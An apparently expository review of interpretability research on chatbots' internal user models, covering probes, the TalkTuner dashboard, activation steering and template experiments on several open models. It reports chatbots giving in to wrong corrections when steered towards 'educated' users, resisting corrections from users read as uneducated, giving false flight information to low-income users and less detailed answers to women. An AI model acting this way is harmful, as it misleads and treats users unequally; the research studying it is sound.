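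The logit lens shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. Chen and colleagues found that the model's guess about the user appears at an earlier layer, but late layers replace it with other words before the model writes its answer. Safety training may be the cause, but the logit lens alone can't establish that.

This finding helps explain how a probe can be more accurate than the model's reply. It also supports the suspicion that a chatbot can refuse to guess a user's gender while its activations contain a guess. But the guess may have appeared only because the researchers asked for one.

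### Reddit users and the TalkTuner study

Because role-played conversations can't establish whether the probes work on real people, Chen and colleagues tested the gender probes on text by 3,044 Reddit users. The reading probe classified 85% of the users correctly, and the control probe 70%. With a sample this large, the sampling error for each figure is under two percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

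The reading probe's result on text by real people is some of the best evidence that it had learned more than the habits of two role-playing models. Its accuracy on gender fell from 0.94 on invented chats to 0.85 on that text. The word-count classifier lost about as much accuracy from a smaller change in data, from GPT-3.5's conversations to Llama-2-Chat's, falling from 0.98 to 0.88 for age and from 0.97 to 0.90 for SES.

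A stronger test would run the word-count classifier on the same Reddit users, because people online often hint at their gender by mentioning a husband or a beard. *How High Is 0.6?* didn't include that comparison. Reddit text, like the OKCupid essays, isn't addressed to a chatbot, so it is weaker evidence about what happens in a chat.

To study real chats, the group built TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard beside it. After each turn, the system runs the probes and displays confidence scores for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can also press a button to strengthen one of these traits, and the system then steers the chatbot with the control probes to rewrite its answer.

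Nineteen people took part in the study. The user model became more accurate as their conversations went on, and after six turns its average accuracy on age, gender and education was 78%. The improvement suggests that the probes were responding to what people wrote, because a fixed guess wouldn't have become more accurate. But if most participants were adults with some college education, always guessing "adult" and "college and beyond" would also have scored well on age and education.

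Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. With so few participants, the 12-point gap could be due to chance. It would also be expected if the model treats users as male until they reveal otherwise, as most of the models in Panda and colleagues' audit did. The model would then be wrong about women until a cue appeared, and those early mistakes would lower their average.

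Neither test checked socioeconomic status against real users, so the reading probe's 0.97 for that trait comes only from role-played conversations. The dashboard still displayed the trait alongside the other three.

Eight participants said the existence and accuracy of the user model surprised them, and seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again. *Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports that participants trusted the chatbot more or less depending on how accurately it had modelled them. The dashboard also exposed stereotyped behaviour, such as less detailed answers for women than for men, which often reduced participants' trust. One participant thought people with low socioeconomic status might feel uncomfortable selecting that label for themselves.

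### Whether the added sentence creates the guess

The text "I think the gender of this user is" naturally continues with a gender, so a capable model is likely to guess one at that point even if it hadn't before. If so, the probe detects a guess that the researchers' prompt elicited, and the dashboard might display guesses that the chatbot would never have made while recommending a hairstyle.

The appended sentence can't change the activations of the user's message, because attention draws only on earlier tokens. It also contains no information about this particular user, so anything the reading probe detects about the user must come from the earlier conversation. But the activations there might contain only separate traces of "dress" and "my boyfriend", which the model combines into "female" only when the sentence prompts it for a gender.

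The control probes need no added sentence, yet on the role-played conversations they scored 0.91 to 0.96, only two or three points below the reading probes. Most of what the reading probes detect therefore seems to be available already when the chatbot begins its answer.

The word-count classifier weakens this reply because it scored higher than the control probes on role-played conversations without first forming any estimate of the user. A control probe could succeed in much the same way, by weighting traces of individual words at the last token, even if the model had never combined them into an estimate of the user.

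On role-played conversations, the control probe for gender was three percentage points less accurate than the reading probe. On the Reddit test, it was 15 points less accurate and made twice as many errors as the reading probe. The added sentence would probably make less difference if the model had already put a complete estimate at the last token.

Still, the gap could exist even if the sentence did not create the guess. The model may have formed an estimate earlier in the text, perhaps at the word that revealed the user's gender, and the sentence may only have prompted the model to retrieve it. A control probe would miss the earlier estimate because it examines a single position.

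The control probe may also have learned something that doesn't carry over to Reddit. At the end of a user's message, much of the activation probably concerns the coming reply, so a probe trained there may rely on the topics that role-played men and women discuss. After the added sentence, the activation is more likely to concern gender itself, whatever the text was about, so a direction found there might work better on new kinds of text. Training a control probe on Reddit users would test this explanation. If its accuracy stayed near 0.70, poor transfer from role-played chats could not be the main cause.

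*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* provides similar evidence from newer models. It uses probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B at the last token of real people's conversations with chatbots. The conversations come from PRISM, which has 8,011 by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and from a second dataset of 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Participants reported their own traits, but neither dataset records SES.

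The measure was macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed members of a group and false assignments to it, and gives every group equal weight. The best probes scored around 40 when distinguishing all the groups, and around 70 when separating two groups of equal size, where random guessing scores about 50. The highest scores were for English proficiency, and the probes for age, gender and education scored no higher.

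Each probe trained on the kind of conversation it had to classify, so a change in the type of text can't explain these low scores. However, the conversations may have contained little evidence about their users. In about three-quarters of the conversations in the larger dataset, the participant started from a prompt the researchers had supplied. Even Kimi K2.6, a much more powerful model, did only modestly better than a constant guess on the gender of PRISM users. To find out whether the added sentence matters, researchers could run reading probes on the same conversations. If those probes did much better, the conversations must have contained the evidence, and the added sentence must have helped the model use it.

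*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) kept the added sentence but gave its probes an extra class for user introductions that contain no information about the trait. Chen and colleagues had trained each probe only on users with an assigned trait, so it always chose a group, even when there was nothing to infer. A probe with the extra class can learn to recognise such cases. But the model still processes the added sentence before the probe reads the activation, so a confident result doesn't show that the model had made the guess before that sentence.

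The objection is therefore strong. The Reddit result is good evidence that Llama-2-Chat-13B can infer gender from real people's writing when a sentence prompts it to. The evidence that it does so unprompted is weaker, because the control probe reached only 0.70 on the same users. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't settle the question, but steering can test it more directly. Chen and colleagues found that the reading probes were less effective than the control probes at steering the model, even though the reading probes were more accurate.

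## Steering the same traits, and the 2025 test on several models

To test whether Llama-2-Chat-13B uses a trait when it writes its answer, Chen and colleagues steered the model without changing the conversation.

### Thirty questions for each trait

The researchers used 30 questions for each of the four traits, choosing ones whose answers might reasonably depend on the trait. At each of layers 20 to 29, in the third quarter of the network, they added a probe's weight vector w, multiplied by N = 8, to the model's activations. If w has length 1, a single addition raises the sum that the probe converts into a probability by 8, enough to move the probability from 50% to 99.97%. The additions also accumulate, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. Steering at this strength therefore tests what the model writes when its activations strongly indicate a certain kind of user, perhaps more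 strongly than a single hint in a real message ever would.

GPT-4 compared two answers to the same question, shown in random order, and chose which suited which kind of user. The table gives the share of questions on which its choice matched the steering, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Trait | Control probe | Reading probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
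| SES | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Even the lowest score, 24 out of 30 questions, would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. The control probes beat the reading probes by at most four questions on any one trait, which is too few to rely on. But over all 120 questions, the control probes failed three times and the reading probes 15 times, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

*Demo of our TalkTuner system* points out that in earlier research on chatbots' representations of their own states, the most accurate probes were not the best for steering either. Besides the general reasons that a good classifier may steer badly, there may be one specific to reading probes. A reading probe's direction comes from the point where the model is about to name a trait, so it may partly encode "say 'female' next", which is little help in an answer about hairstyles.

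The control probes' success also bears on the worry that the sentence added for the reading probes creates the guess. Even without that sentence, the model can evidently respond to a direction found at the end of an ordinary message. But ordinary messages may not move the activations far enough along that direction to affect the answer.

### Flights to Hawaii and the price of an apartment

In a public talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) showed the chatbot's answers to one of the SES questions before and after steering. The user lives in Boston and asks for the best way to get to Hawaii for a holiday. The message doesn't mention money, and the probe put the user in the middle group. Without steering, the chatbot wrote that plenty of airlines offered "direct or connecting flights" and named Hawaiian Airlines, Alaska Airlines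 and Delta.

After the researchers steered the model towards low SES, it replied just as cheerfully, but told the user that "there are no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii" and suggested connecting through Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle. In Chen and colleagues' published list of questions, this user starts from Los Angeles instead of Boston, and Los Angeles has many direct flights to Hawaii.

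The two Boston answers contradict each other about whether a direct flight exists. A travel agent might reasonably suggest a cheaper connecting flight to a customer on a tight budget, but that customer would still know that a direct flight existed. If the chatbot's own estimate of a user's status had the same effect as steering, a poorer user could get false information and have no reason to suspect it.

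The example doesn't show how often this happens, though. Chatbots make mistakes about flights without any steering, and steering this strong might cause factual errors whatever its direction. To attribute the denial to steering toward low SES, researchers would need many answers to the same question, including some produced with equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

The price results are harder to explain as general disruption. Chen's group asked the model to suggest cars and New York apartments, then steered it towards upper SES with gradually increasing strength N. According to *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the suggestions became more expensive as N grew. Random damage to the activations might change the prices, but there is no obvious reason it would raise them step by step. The gradual change also suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on a very large N.

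However, a direction that represented expensive things, rather than a wealthy user, would produce the same pattern. One could test this by steering the model while asking what car a struggling student in a novel should drive. The answer should still be a fairly cheap car if the direction represents the user's status, but might be an expensive one if it represents luxury in general.

### Questions, judge and controls

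The success rates are evidence that steering works, because a direction with no effect on the answers would score about 0.50 even on questions about hairstyles and holidays. But because of how the questions were chosen, the rates can't be used to estimate how common the effect is. Most people ask chatbots about things like spreadsheets and recipes, and the answers to those questions may barely depend on age or gender.

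GPT-4, the judge, had to choose between two answers, so a small hint in one of them could be enough to decide the choice. An answer that changes completely and one that only adds a remark about retirement each count as one success. The scores therefore measure how reliably steering makes a recognisable difference, but give little information about how large that difference is.

GPT-4 probably also relied on stereotypes to recognise which answer was for whom. That is acceptable for testing whether the chatbot tailors its answers in stereotyped ways, but this approach would miss less familiar effects, such as the chatbot checking its arithmetic less carefully for one group than another.

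Chen and colleagues did not report a control that steered with random directions, an omission that matters more for some traits than for others. Steering in a random direction is unlikely to make a chatbot recommend pearl pins. But strong steering in almost any direction can make text simpler or more repetitive, and GPT-4 might classify such text as an answer to a child or to someone with little schooling. This could account for part of the perfect scores for age and education.

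An informal forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, tested the education direction in the same model, with a random direction as a control. The model received a chat in which it had already solved a school maths problem correctly, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The test measured how often the model gave in on 1,000 such problems. A later pilot reversed the roles, so that the user was right and the model wrong.

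| Steering | Model accepts a wrong correction | Model accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards college-educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards uneducated | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction, same size | no change | 85% |

Because each problem has a known answer, the scoring doesn't depend on a judge's idea of how educated people talk. The random push had almost no effect, so the size of the push alone can't explain the results. Without steering, the model accepted right corrections 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Steering towards "educated" shrank that gap to 2.5 points, so the model barely distinguished right corrections from wrong ones. Steering towards "uneducated" left the gap almost unchanged, at 25 points, but made the model less likely to accept either kind of correction. A user the model took to be uneducated would therefore have more trouble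 correcting its mistakes.

A random direction is a weak control, though, because in a space with 5,120 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so it may do very little. A harder control would steer with the age or gender direction at the same strength. If those directions also made the model give in, the education result would be weaker evidence of a response to the user's schooling and could instead reflect a general shift towards agreeing. The post covers one task in what its author calls "one old model", and its pilot needs repeating.

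### From a Rolls-Royce to an answer

In an ordinary chat, nobody adds a vector to the activations, so a user model can shape the answer only if something in the message changes the chatbot's estimate of the user and that estimate changes what the chatbot writes. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. Here the cause is a cue in the message, the mediator is the user model and the outcome is the answer.

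Suppose two users ask a chatbot for a hotel in Paris. One writes, "I have a Rolls-Royce car", the other writes, "I have a Kia car", and the chatbot suggests a more expensive hotel to the owner of the Rolls-Royce. It may have done so because the car raised its estimate of the user's SES. But the word "Rolls-Royce" could also make luxury hotels more likely to appear in the answer without any estimate of the user. In their talk, Viégas and Wattenberg asked how to tell a user model from such "simple word associations".

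To test the link from the cue to the user model, Viégas and Wattenberg put car brands ranging from cheap to expensive into two sentences. In the first, the user owns the car, and in the second, George told the user that a friend of his owns it. A probe that merely detects luxury words should output a higher SES for more expensive brands in both sentences, while a probe that tracks the user should respond mainly to the first. They treated the link as confirmed after this comparison. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", which is less clear-cut because a rich father is some evidence of a well-off child.

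This test addresses a weakness that accuracy scores can't. A word-count classifier like the one in *How High Is 0.6?* gives "Rolls-Royce" nearly the same weight whoever owns the car, so it couldn't distinguish the user's wealth from that of George's friend. The paper likewise concludes that researchers need data in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait. Its criticism applies only to the first link, because it didn't test whether the model uses what a probe detects.

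Viégas and Wattenberg tested the second link, from the user model to the answer, by steering. The Hawaii answers were their example.

Mediation analysis can also put a number on the whole chain. Let Y(c, m) be the average hotel price that the chatbot suggests when the message mentions car c and the user model has the value m. Write R for the Rolls-Royce, K for the Kia, and m(R) and m(K) for the estimates that the two messages produce. Then

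total effect = Y(R, m(R)) − Y(K, m(K))

indirect effect = Y(K, m(R)) − Y(K, m(K))

To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the Kia in the message but replaces the model's estimate of the user with the one it would have formed after reading about the Rolls-Royce. Suppose the average price is $400 for the Rolls-Royce owner and $150 for the Kia owner, and the Kia owner's price rises to $300 after this change. The total effect is $250 and the indirect effect is $150, so 60% of the difference passes through the user model. Word associations could account for the other $100.

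Testing the two links separately doesn't measure this indirect effect, partly because the interventions may differ in size. The formula changes the estimate from m(K) to m(R), which may be a small change, whereas adding eight times a probe's weight vector at ten layers may be a far larger change than any car brand would cause. A model that responds strongly to the large change might hardly respond to the small one.

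The two tests can also succeed because of different parts of the same direction. For example, an activation might have two numbers, where mentioning a Rolls-Royce raises only the first and the model sets its hotel prices using only the second. If both numbers are higher for wealthy users in the training conversations, the probe learns the direction (1, 1). Its reading rises when a user mentions a Rolls-Royce because the first number rises, and steering along (1, 1) raises the hotel prices because it raises the second number. Both tests succeed even though mentioning the car doesn't affect the prices.

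A researcher can easily check for this error by comparing the answers to the two messages without changing the activations. In the two-number example, the answers would be the same, so there would be no effect for a user model to mediate. If the answers differ, the researcher can change the car while holding the activation's component along the direction fixed, and see how much of the difference remains.

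### The 2025 poster on several chatbots

In 2025, Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the claim from Llama-2-Chat-13B to several open-weight chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?*. They presented it at the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, part of the machine-learning conference ICML. The workshop's poster list links to a poster but not to a full paper. Neither the poster's text nor the abstract names the models or gives separate results for them.

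The poster's headline is that the user model is causal "in all tested LLMs". It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is without the number of models. Three models from one family would be much weaker evidence than ten from different companies. The claim is at most that the same procedure worked in each model, and the effects might be strong in one and barely detectable in another.

Chen and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract, where they write that mediation analysis "suggests" a causal role for the user model. They also call the analysis delicate, because it depends on subtle cues that other variables can confound.

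To study the link from the cue to the user model, the researchers again trained linear probes on role-played conversations. The probes separated users by all four traits, but the doubts about the wording of such conversations apply here too.

The test on Reddit comments is more informative. Probes trained only on role-played conversations identified the self-reported gender of real commenters with 89.5% accuracy. The group's best result on Reddit users in 2024 was a balanced accuracy of 85%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women, so the larger group doesn't dominate. If the 89.5% is ordinary accuracy and the sample contained more of one gender, some of the apparent improvement could come from the change of measure. The poster also doesn't specify which model achieved the 89.5%.

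The researchers also measured how much each word influenced the probe's prediction by deleting one word at a time from the user's message and recording the change. If deleting "dress" from a message about a formal event sharply lowers the score for "female", the prediction depended heavily on that word. This test can show whether a probe relies on sensible cues or on incidental phrasing, but it can't show that the model has formed an estimate of the user, because deleting words would also change the prediction of a classifier that only counts words.

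To test whether the user model affects the answer, Chen and colleagues steered the models on 120 requests, the same number as in 2024. They report that the answers changed dramatically and the suggested prices again rose as they steered towards higher socioeconomic status.

They then compared steering with telling the model about the user in the prompt, and report that the two had the same effect on the answers. This adds to the 2024 evidence because it suggests that the direction affects the answer in much the same way as real information about the user. If steering only disrupted the model or pushed it towards luxury, there would be no particular reason for its answers to match those for a user who states a high income.

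The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers measured "the same", which the poster doesn't explain. If they used a forced choice between two answers, as in 2024, both methods could score close to 100% while producing quite different text. A better measure would compare the size of the changes, for example in the average price of the apartments suggested under each method.

The comparison also relies on users who state their trait outright, and it shows that steering changes the answer in a similar way to such a statement. But the hypothesis about user models concerns people who only hint at who they are, and a hint may move the activations much less than a statement does, or in a different direction. A closer test would compare the effects of steering and of a hint, such as a mention of a Rolls-Royce, on the same 120 requests.

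## Stated identity against stereotyped topics in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández object to Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations because a language model that plays a teenage girl or a working-class user conveys the trait mostly through stereotypes. Stereotype and identity go together in such data, so more of it can't show which of them a probe detects.

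Neplenbroek and her co-authors instead wrote the users' messages from templates, so they could vary identity and topic separately. For example, a simulated user can say he is a man and then ask for advice on designing clothes. The chatbot's estimate of his gender should stay at "male" if it follows his stated identity, but drift towards "female" if it follows the topic.

### Templates instead of role-play

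The study covers 13 user groups: four for age (child, teenager, adult, older adult), three for gender (female, male, non-binary), four for race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, white) and two for socioeconomic status (high and low income). It does not cover education. Each conversation opens with an introduction such as "Hi, I'm a woman", or with a greeting that reveals nothing about the user. In each of the six rounds that follow, the user mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asks for help, as in "I am really into clothing design. Do you have any recommendations?", and the chatbot replies.

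The researchers filled the templates with 404 items that suggest a particular group, such as beer for men and going to the mall for teenagers. More than half of the items are hobbies. The researchers took the character traits from an existing test of social bias and the other items from 141 social-science articles. An item qualified if an article called it a stereotype or reported that the group actually prefers it, so some items are fair evidence about the user. The researchers found no items for non-binary people. Neutral conversations mention things like bread, water and watching movies.

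| Introduction | Topics | Combinations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | Neutral | 1 | 250 |
| No identity | Typical of one group | 12 | 3,000 |
| Stated identity | Neutral | 13 | 3,250 |
| Stated identity | Typical of a different group | 30 | 7,500 |

The researchers gave these 14,000 conversations to three chatbots: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, whose developers also released its training data. The stereotyped conversations unintentionally differ from the neutral ones by including remarks about the user's character, such as friends joking that the user is lazy, because the researchers could think of no neutral character traits.

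### Probes, surprisal and answers

The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone, each followed by the sentence "I think the [trait] of this user is". This training data contained no hobbies or drinks, so the probes could not directly learn to associate beer with men. This is a large improvement on probes trained on role-played chats. The researchers also trained a "no information" class on the plain greetings. They applied the probes after the introduction and after one, three and six further rounds, inserting the same sentence each time and then removing it. They averaged the results over the last five layers.

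The probes classified the introductions perfectly, as expected, since the introductions state the trait. It is less certain that they still work after six rounds of conversation, which look nothing like their training data. When users stated no identity and discussed only neutral topics, such as bread or movies, the right answer was always "no information". Yet Gemma's age probe classified all of these users as children, and Llama's did so in 90% of its readings. Gemma's probes also assigned a gender and a socioeconomic group in at least 96% of readings, while Llama's and OLMo's nearly always chose "no information" for both traits.

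A second measure, surprisal, needs no training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word w, given the text before it:

surprisal(w) = −log p(w | text)

Suppose a model assigns "male" a probability of 0.5, "female" 0.25 and "non-binary" 0.01 after "I think the gender of this user is". Using base-2 logarithms, the surprisals are 1, 2 and about 6.6. The researchers recorded the group whose name had the lowest surprisal, and so the highest probability. If a group had several names, such as "teenager" and "adolescent", they used the most probable one.

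Surprisal has no equivalent of "no information". One name nearly always has the lowest surprisal, even if the model gives them all tiny probabilities and is more likely to write something else. Names can also tie. When users told Gemma that they were children and then discussed topics typical of older adults, "child" and "older adult" each had the lowest surprisal in 99.6% of conversations. Gemma's surprisal results for age therefore mean little, and the tables below omit them.

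Finally, the researchers asked the chatbots direct questions of the form "What is my gender?" They also made five indirect requests for each trait, whose answers should depend on that trait, such as what to wear to a black-tie wedding or whether the user could afford a house. They used a keyword search to classify the answers and counted an answer only if it named exactly one group. For gender, they also counted pronouns.

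### How long a stated identity lasts

The easiest test is whether a chatbot keeps track of an identity the user has stated. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined this in their four models. This table gives the percentage of cases in which each measure matched the stated identity after six rounds on neutral topics.

| Model | Trait | Probe | Surprisal | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
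| Gemma 2 | Age | 87 | – | 55 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 | Gender | 94 | 69 | 15 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 | SES | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Age | 99 | 92 | 91 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 | Gender | 94 | 77 | 61 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 | SES | 99 | 100 | 97 | 21 |
| OLMo 2 | Age | 67 | 87 | 25 | 43 |
| OLMo 2 | Gender | 44 | 90 | 4 | 44 |
| OLMo 2 | SES | 92 | 100 | 7 | 0 |

Llama's probes stayed above 90% accuracy throughout the conversation. OLMo's fell to 67% for age and 44% for gender, but the surprisal results indicate that the model still had the information its probes no longer detected. After women had stated their gender and discussed six neutral topics, OLMo's probe classified them correctly in only 9% of readings, while "female" had the lowest surprisal in 99.6% of the same conversations. "Female" wasn't OLMo's default, because it had the lowest surprisal in only 16% of neutral conversations in which the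 user had stated no identity.

Gemma's probes give another sign of this problem. Their accuracy on most traits dropped after the first round, then held steady or rose. We would not expect accuracy to recover if the model were losing track of its user. The initial drop could easily occur, however, if the probes were trained on one-line greetings and the conversation then moved to a topic such as soup.

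The chatbots' answers can also understate how much information about the user a model retains. After six rounds, Gemma never named the user's income group when asked directly, although its probe and its surprisal values both identified the group almost perfectly. It mostly declined to answer or named no group. On the indirect questions about age, Gemma named the right group in 38% of answers, no group in 56%, several groups in 5% and a single wrong group in 0.4%.

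The SES result is partly due to the keyword search. When the researchers read a sample of the answers, they found that Llama suggested "high-end options" to users with high incomes and "affordable" ones to users with low incomes. Such differences matter to a user, but the search didn't count them because the answers never named an income group.

### When the user states nothing

The next table covers users who discussed stereotyped topics without stating an identity. It shows the percentage-point change, relative to neutral conversations, in how often each model's probe and surprisal values pointed to the stereotyped group.

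| Topics typical of | Gemma 2, probe / surprisal | Llama 3.1, probe / surprisal | OLMo 2, probe / surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +57 / +23 | +20 / 0 | 0 / +58 |
| Men | +11 / +37 | +11 / +17 | +9 / +10 |
| High SES | +47 / +52 | 0 / 0 | 0 / +16 |
| Low SES | +9 / +3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / +46 |
| Children | 0 / – | +4 / +37 | +35 / +20 |
| Teenagers | +42 / – | +20 / +6 | +1 / +66 |
| Adults | +11 / – | +12 / +1 | +8 / −5 |
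| Older adults | +21 / – | +1 / 0 | +2 / 0 |

Topics affected gender in all three models on at least one measure, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. OLMo's probe never classified users who discussed stereotypically female topics as women, while "female" rose from 16% to 74% on the surprisal measure. The same probe had missed most of the women who stated their gender, so this result is poor evidence that the topics had no effect on OLMo.

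Llama's results for SES have a different explanation. Its probe chose "no information" every time, and "low" had lower surprisal than "high" in every conversation, including those about bread and water. Llama probably had no estimate of SES, and "low" was just the likelier word, although the surprisal result alone would suggest that Llama infers that all its users are poor. Neither measure changed when the topics suggested wealth, so these results show no sign that Llama infers a user's income from a few foods and hobbies.

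When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2.4% of the time. Their answers to the indirect questions changed more. Gemma treated the user as a woman in 40% of answers after stereotypically female topics, up from 20% after neutral ones, and as a man in 35% after stereotypically male topics, also up from 20%. Llama's corresponding increases were under three percentage points. Its answers changed more with topics stereotyped by race, naming a Hispanic identity in 34% of cases after stereotypically Hispanic topics and never after neutral ones. However, one of these questions asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. Since the story requires a culture, a model may well take one from the food the user has just mentioned, without having inferred anything about the user before the question.

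### A man who discusses clothing design

The most demanding test is a conversation in which the user's stated identity conflicts with the stereotype of the topic. For example, one simulated user tells Gemma that he is male and then asks about clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies. Right after such an introduction, the probe always classifies the user as male. The table shows how the probe classified 250 such men after six rounds of conversation, alongside men who discussed neutral topics.

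| Measure | Neutral topics: male / female | Female topics: male / female |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.8% / 0.2% | 55.8% / 41.4% |
| Lowest surprisal | 99.6% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 50.4% |
| Answer to the direct question | 13.2% / 0% | 7.2% / 0% |
| Answers to indirect questions | 56.5% / 0.6% | 46.4% / 8.6% |

Here the probe and the surprisal values agree closely. Six rounds of talk about hobbies nearly cancelled the effect of a plain statement of gender, even though the statement was still in the conversation. Gemma never called these men women when asked directly, so a user who checked that way would have no warning. But about one in twelve of its answers to the indirect questions treated the man as a woman.

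That last figure may not depend only on what Gemma infers about the user's gender. One of the five questions was "Write a story in third person about me doing my favorite hobby." A model that associates clothing design with women may write "she" because of the hobby, as it might in a story about a stranger. Asking for a story about the user's male neighbour, who also designs clothes, would help to separate the effect of the hobby from the model's inference about the user. If Gemma wrote "she" for the neighbour as well, writing "she" for the user would be weak evidence that it had misjudged the user's gender.

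Conflicts between stated gender and stereotyped topics also affected the other two models. Llama's probe classified 39% of readings as male when women discussed stereotypically male topics, and 29% as female when men discussed stereotypically female ones. OLMo's probe never classified men as female on stereotypically female topics, but it classified them as male in only 42% of readings, down from 81%. Results for non-binary users were worst in Gemma, whose probe output the stereotyped gender more often than the stated one. On stereotypically female topics, it classified 60% of readings as female and 37% as non-binary.

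Stated SES was more robust to stereotyped topics. In Gemma, topics typical of low incomes led the probe to misclassify 17% of readings for users who had stated a high income. In Llama, the probe's accuracy for the same users fell from 98% to 77%, but all its errors were "no information" rather than "low", so the topics seem to have obscured the stated income without replacing it with a low one.

Some clashes between stated age and topic improved the probe's accuracy. Gemma's probe correctly classified stated teenagers in 76% of readings after neutral topics and in 95% after topics typical of adults. This is probably because the probe tends to predict "child", and adult topics shift its prediction to the next best fit, which is the stated age. Averaging over all age clashes would hide this effect and understate the topics' influence.

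### Steering back to the stated identity

The researchers then tried to undo the effect of the topics by adding the probes' weights for the stated group at ten layers. They multiplied the weights by 1 in Llama, 2 in OLMo and 200 in Gemma, where the weights were about 100 times smaller than in Llama. They steered the models this way while measuring surprisal and asking questions, but not during the conversation itself. They didn't use the probes to judge the result, which is sensible, because adding a probe's weights raises its score even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

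Surprisal is an easy test of steering, because it measures which word is more likely at the same point where the researchers trained the probes. A direction that merely made the word "male" more likely would pass. By this measure, steering looks extremely effective. For nearly every clash, the word for the stated group was the more likely one in over 77% of conversations, and often in all of them. The exceptions were non-binary users in Llama, at 53–55%, and some users in Gemma: Hispanic users who discussed Asian or Black topics, at about 70%, and adults who discussed topics typical of teenagers, at 72%.

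The indirect questions are a better test. Here are the percentages of answers that named only the stated gender:

| User | Model | Neutral topics | Clashing topics | Clashing topics, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Gemma 2 | 57 | 46 | 81 |
| Man | Llama 3.1 | 66 | 63 | 66 |
| Man | OLMo 2 | 34 | 32 | 83 |
| Woman | Gemma 2 | 52 | 41 | 69 |
| Woman | Llama 3.1 | 59 | 54 | 87 |
| Woman | OLMo 2 | 34 | 26 | 92 |

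For these users, answers that named only the wrong gender disappeared. However, in five of the six rows, steering did more than cancel the effect of the topics. The last column is far higher than the neutral one, so the steered models mentioned the user's gender much more often than they would have if the user had talked about a neutral topic such as bread. Llama did worse with non-binary users when steered, naming their gender in 62% of answers instead of 69%.

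In the conversation with the man who discussed clothing design, at a strength of 200, Gemma wrote a fluent story about a man called Michael in his vegetable garden. At 500, it wrote that Michael was sitting in his "working son", and at still higher strengths it kept repeating a phrase about getting a son. "Son" is one of the nine words that the introductions used for men. The direction apparently pushes Gemma towards particular words, in addition to whatever information it carries about the user, as one would expect of a reading probe.

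When users had not stated their identity, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead. This reduced gendered answers in Gemma by five to seven points, but it made several stereotypes more frequent in Llama, where "Hispanic", for example, rose from 34% to 42% of answers. This may be because steering leaves traces of the topics in the activations, so ablation might have worked better.

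### Real conversations

Real conversations rarely contain six rounds of concentrated stereotypes. In 2026 the three researchers and Gabriele Sarti studied real conversations in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. Their probes for age, gender and education did only modestly better than chance. They also measured whether a conversation changes the advice a model gives afterward.

The researchers added questions about government benefits, medical care, law, politics and what salary to ask for to every conversation, with 50 questions in each domain. They ran them on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and averaged the answers within each domain. Many differences between demographic groups were statistically significant, but all were small. Recommended salaries for the most distinct groups differed by $342 on average and $883 at most, though those for individual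 conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. In the other domains, the largest gap between groups was about two questions out of 50.

Most of that variation was associated with the topic. The researchers fitted regression models that predicted the advice from the users' self-reported traits, the topic, and features such as emotion, politeness and readability. Topics were generally the strongest predictors. For Llama's salary advice on the larger dataset, the regression explained 78% of the variance. Recommended salaries were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after conversations about tight budgets or job hunting.

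They also compared pairs of users directly. This table gives the average difference between two users' recommended salaries in Gemma 3:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discuss the same topic differ by $1,483, partly because the topics are broad. This dataset has only 22 of them, plus a remainder that fits none. Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, while changing the group adds $4 to $25.

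Some groups discuss certain topics more than others, though. Younger people talk more about job hunting, which helps explain why they receive slightly lower salary recommendations. When the researchers added topics to their regressions, the influence of demographic traits shrank by about 15% on average. A chatbot can therefore treat groups differently without estimating anyone's age, and telling it to ignore the user's characteristics may not help. When the researchers tried this, it worked only for the political questions.

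These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that chatbots respond to their users' identity and not to the topic. But they don't show that user models are irrelevant, because the regressions used people's real traits, not the chatbot's estimates of them. An inaccurate user model built from stereotypes would look like an effect of topic. For example, if a chatbot mistakes a man who designs clothes for a woman and advises him accordingly, his topic will predict the advice but his real gender won't.

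Participants in the larger dataset received ready-made opening prompts at random, so a prompt about luxury travel was no evidence of a participant's wealth. Llama still recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury. It may have wrongly inferred that the participant was rich, or the talk of luxury may have made large numbers more likely. The study didn't intervene on the activations, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

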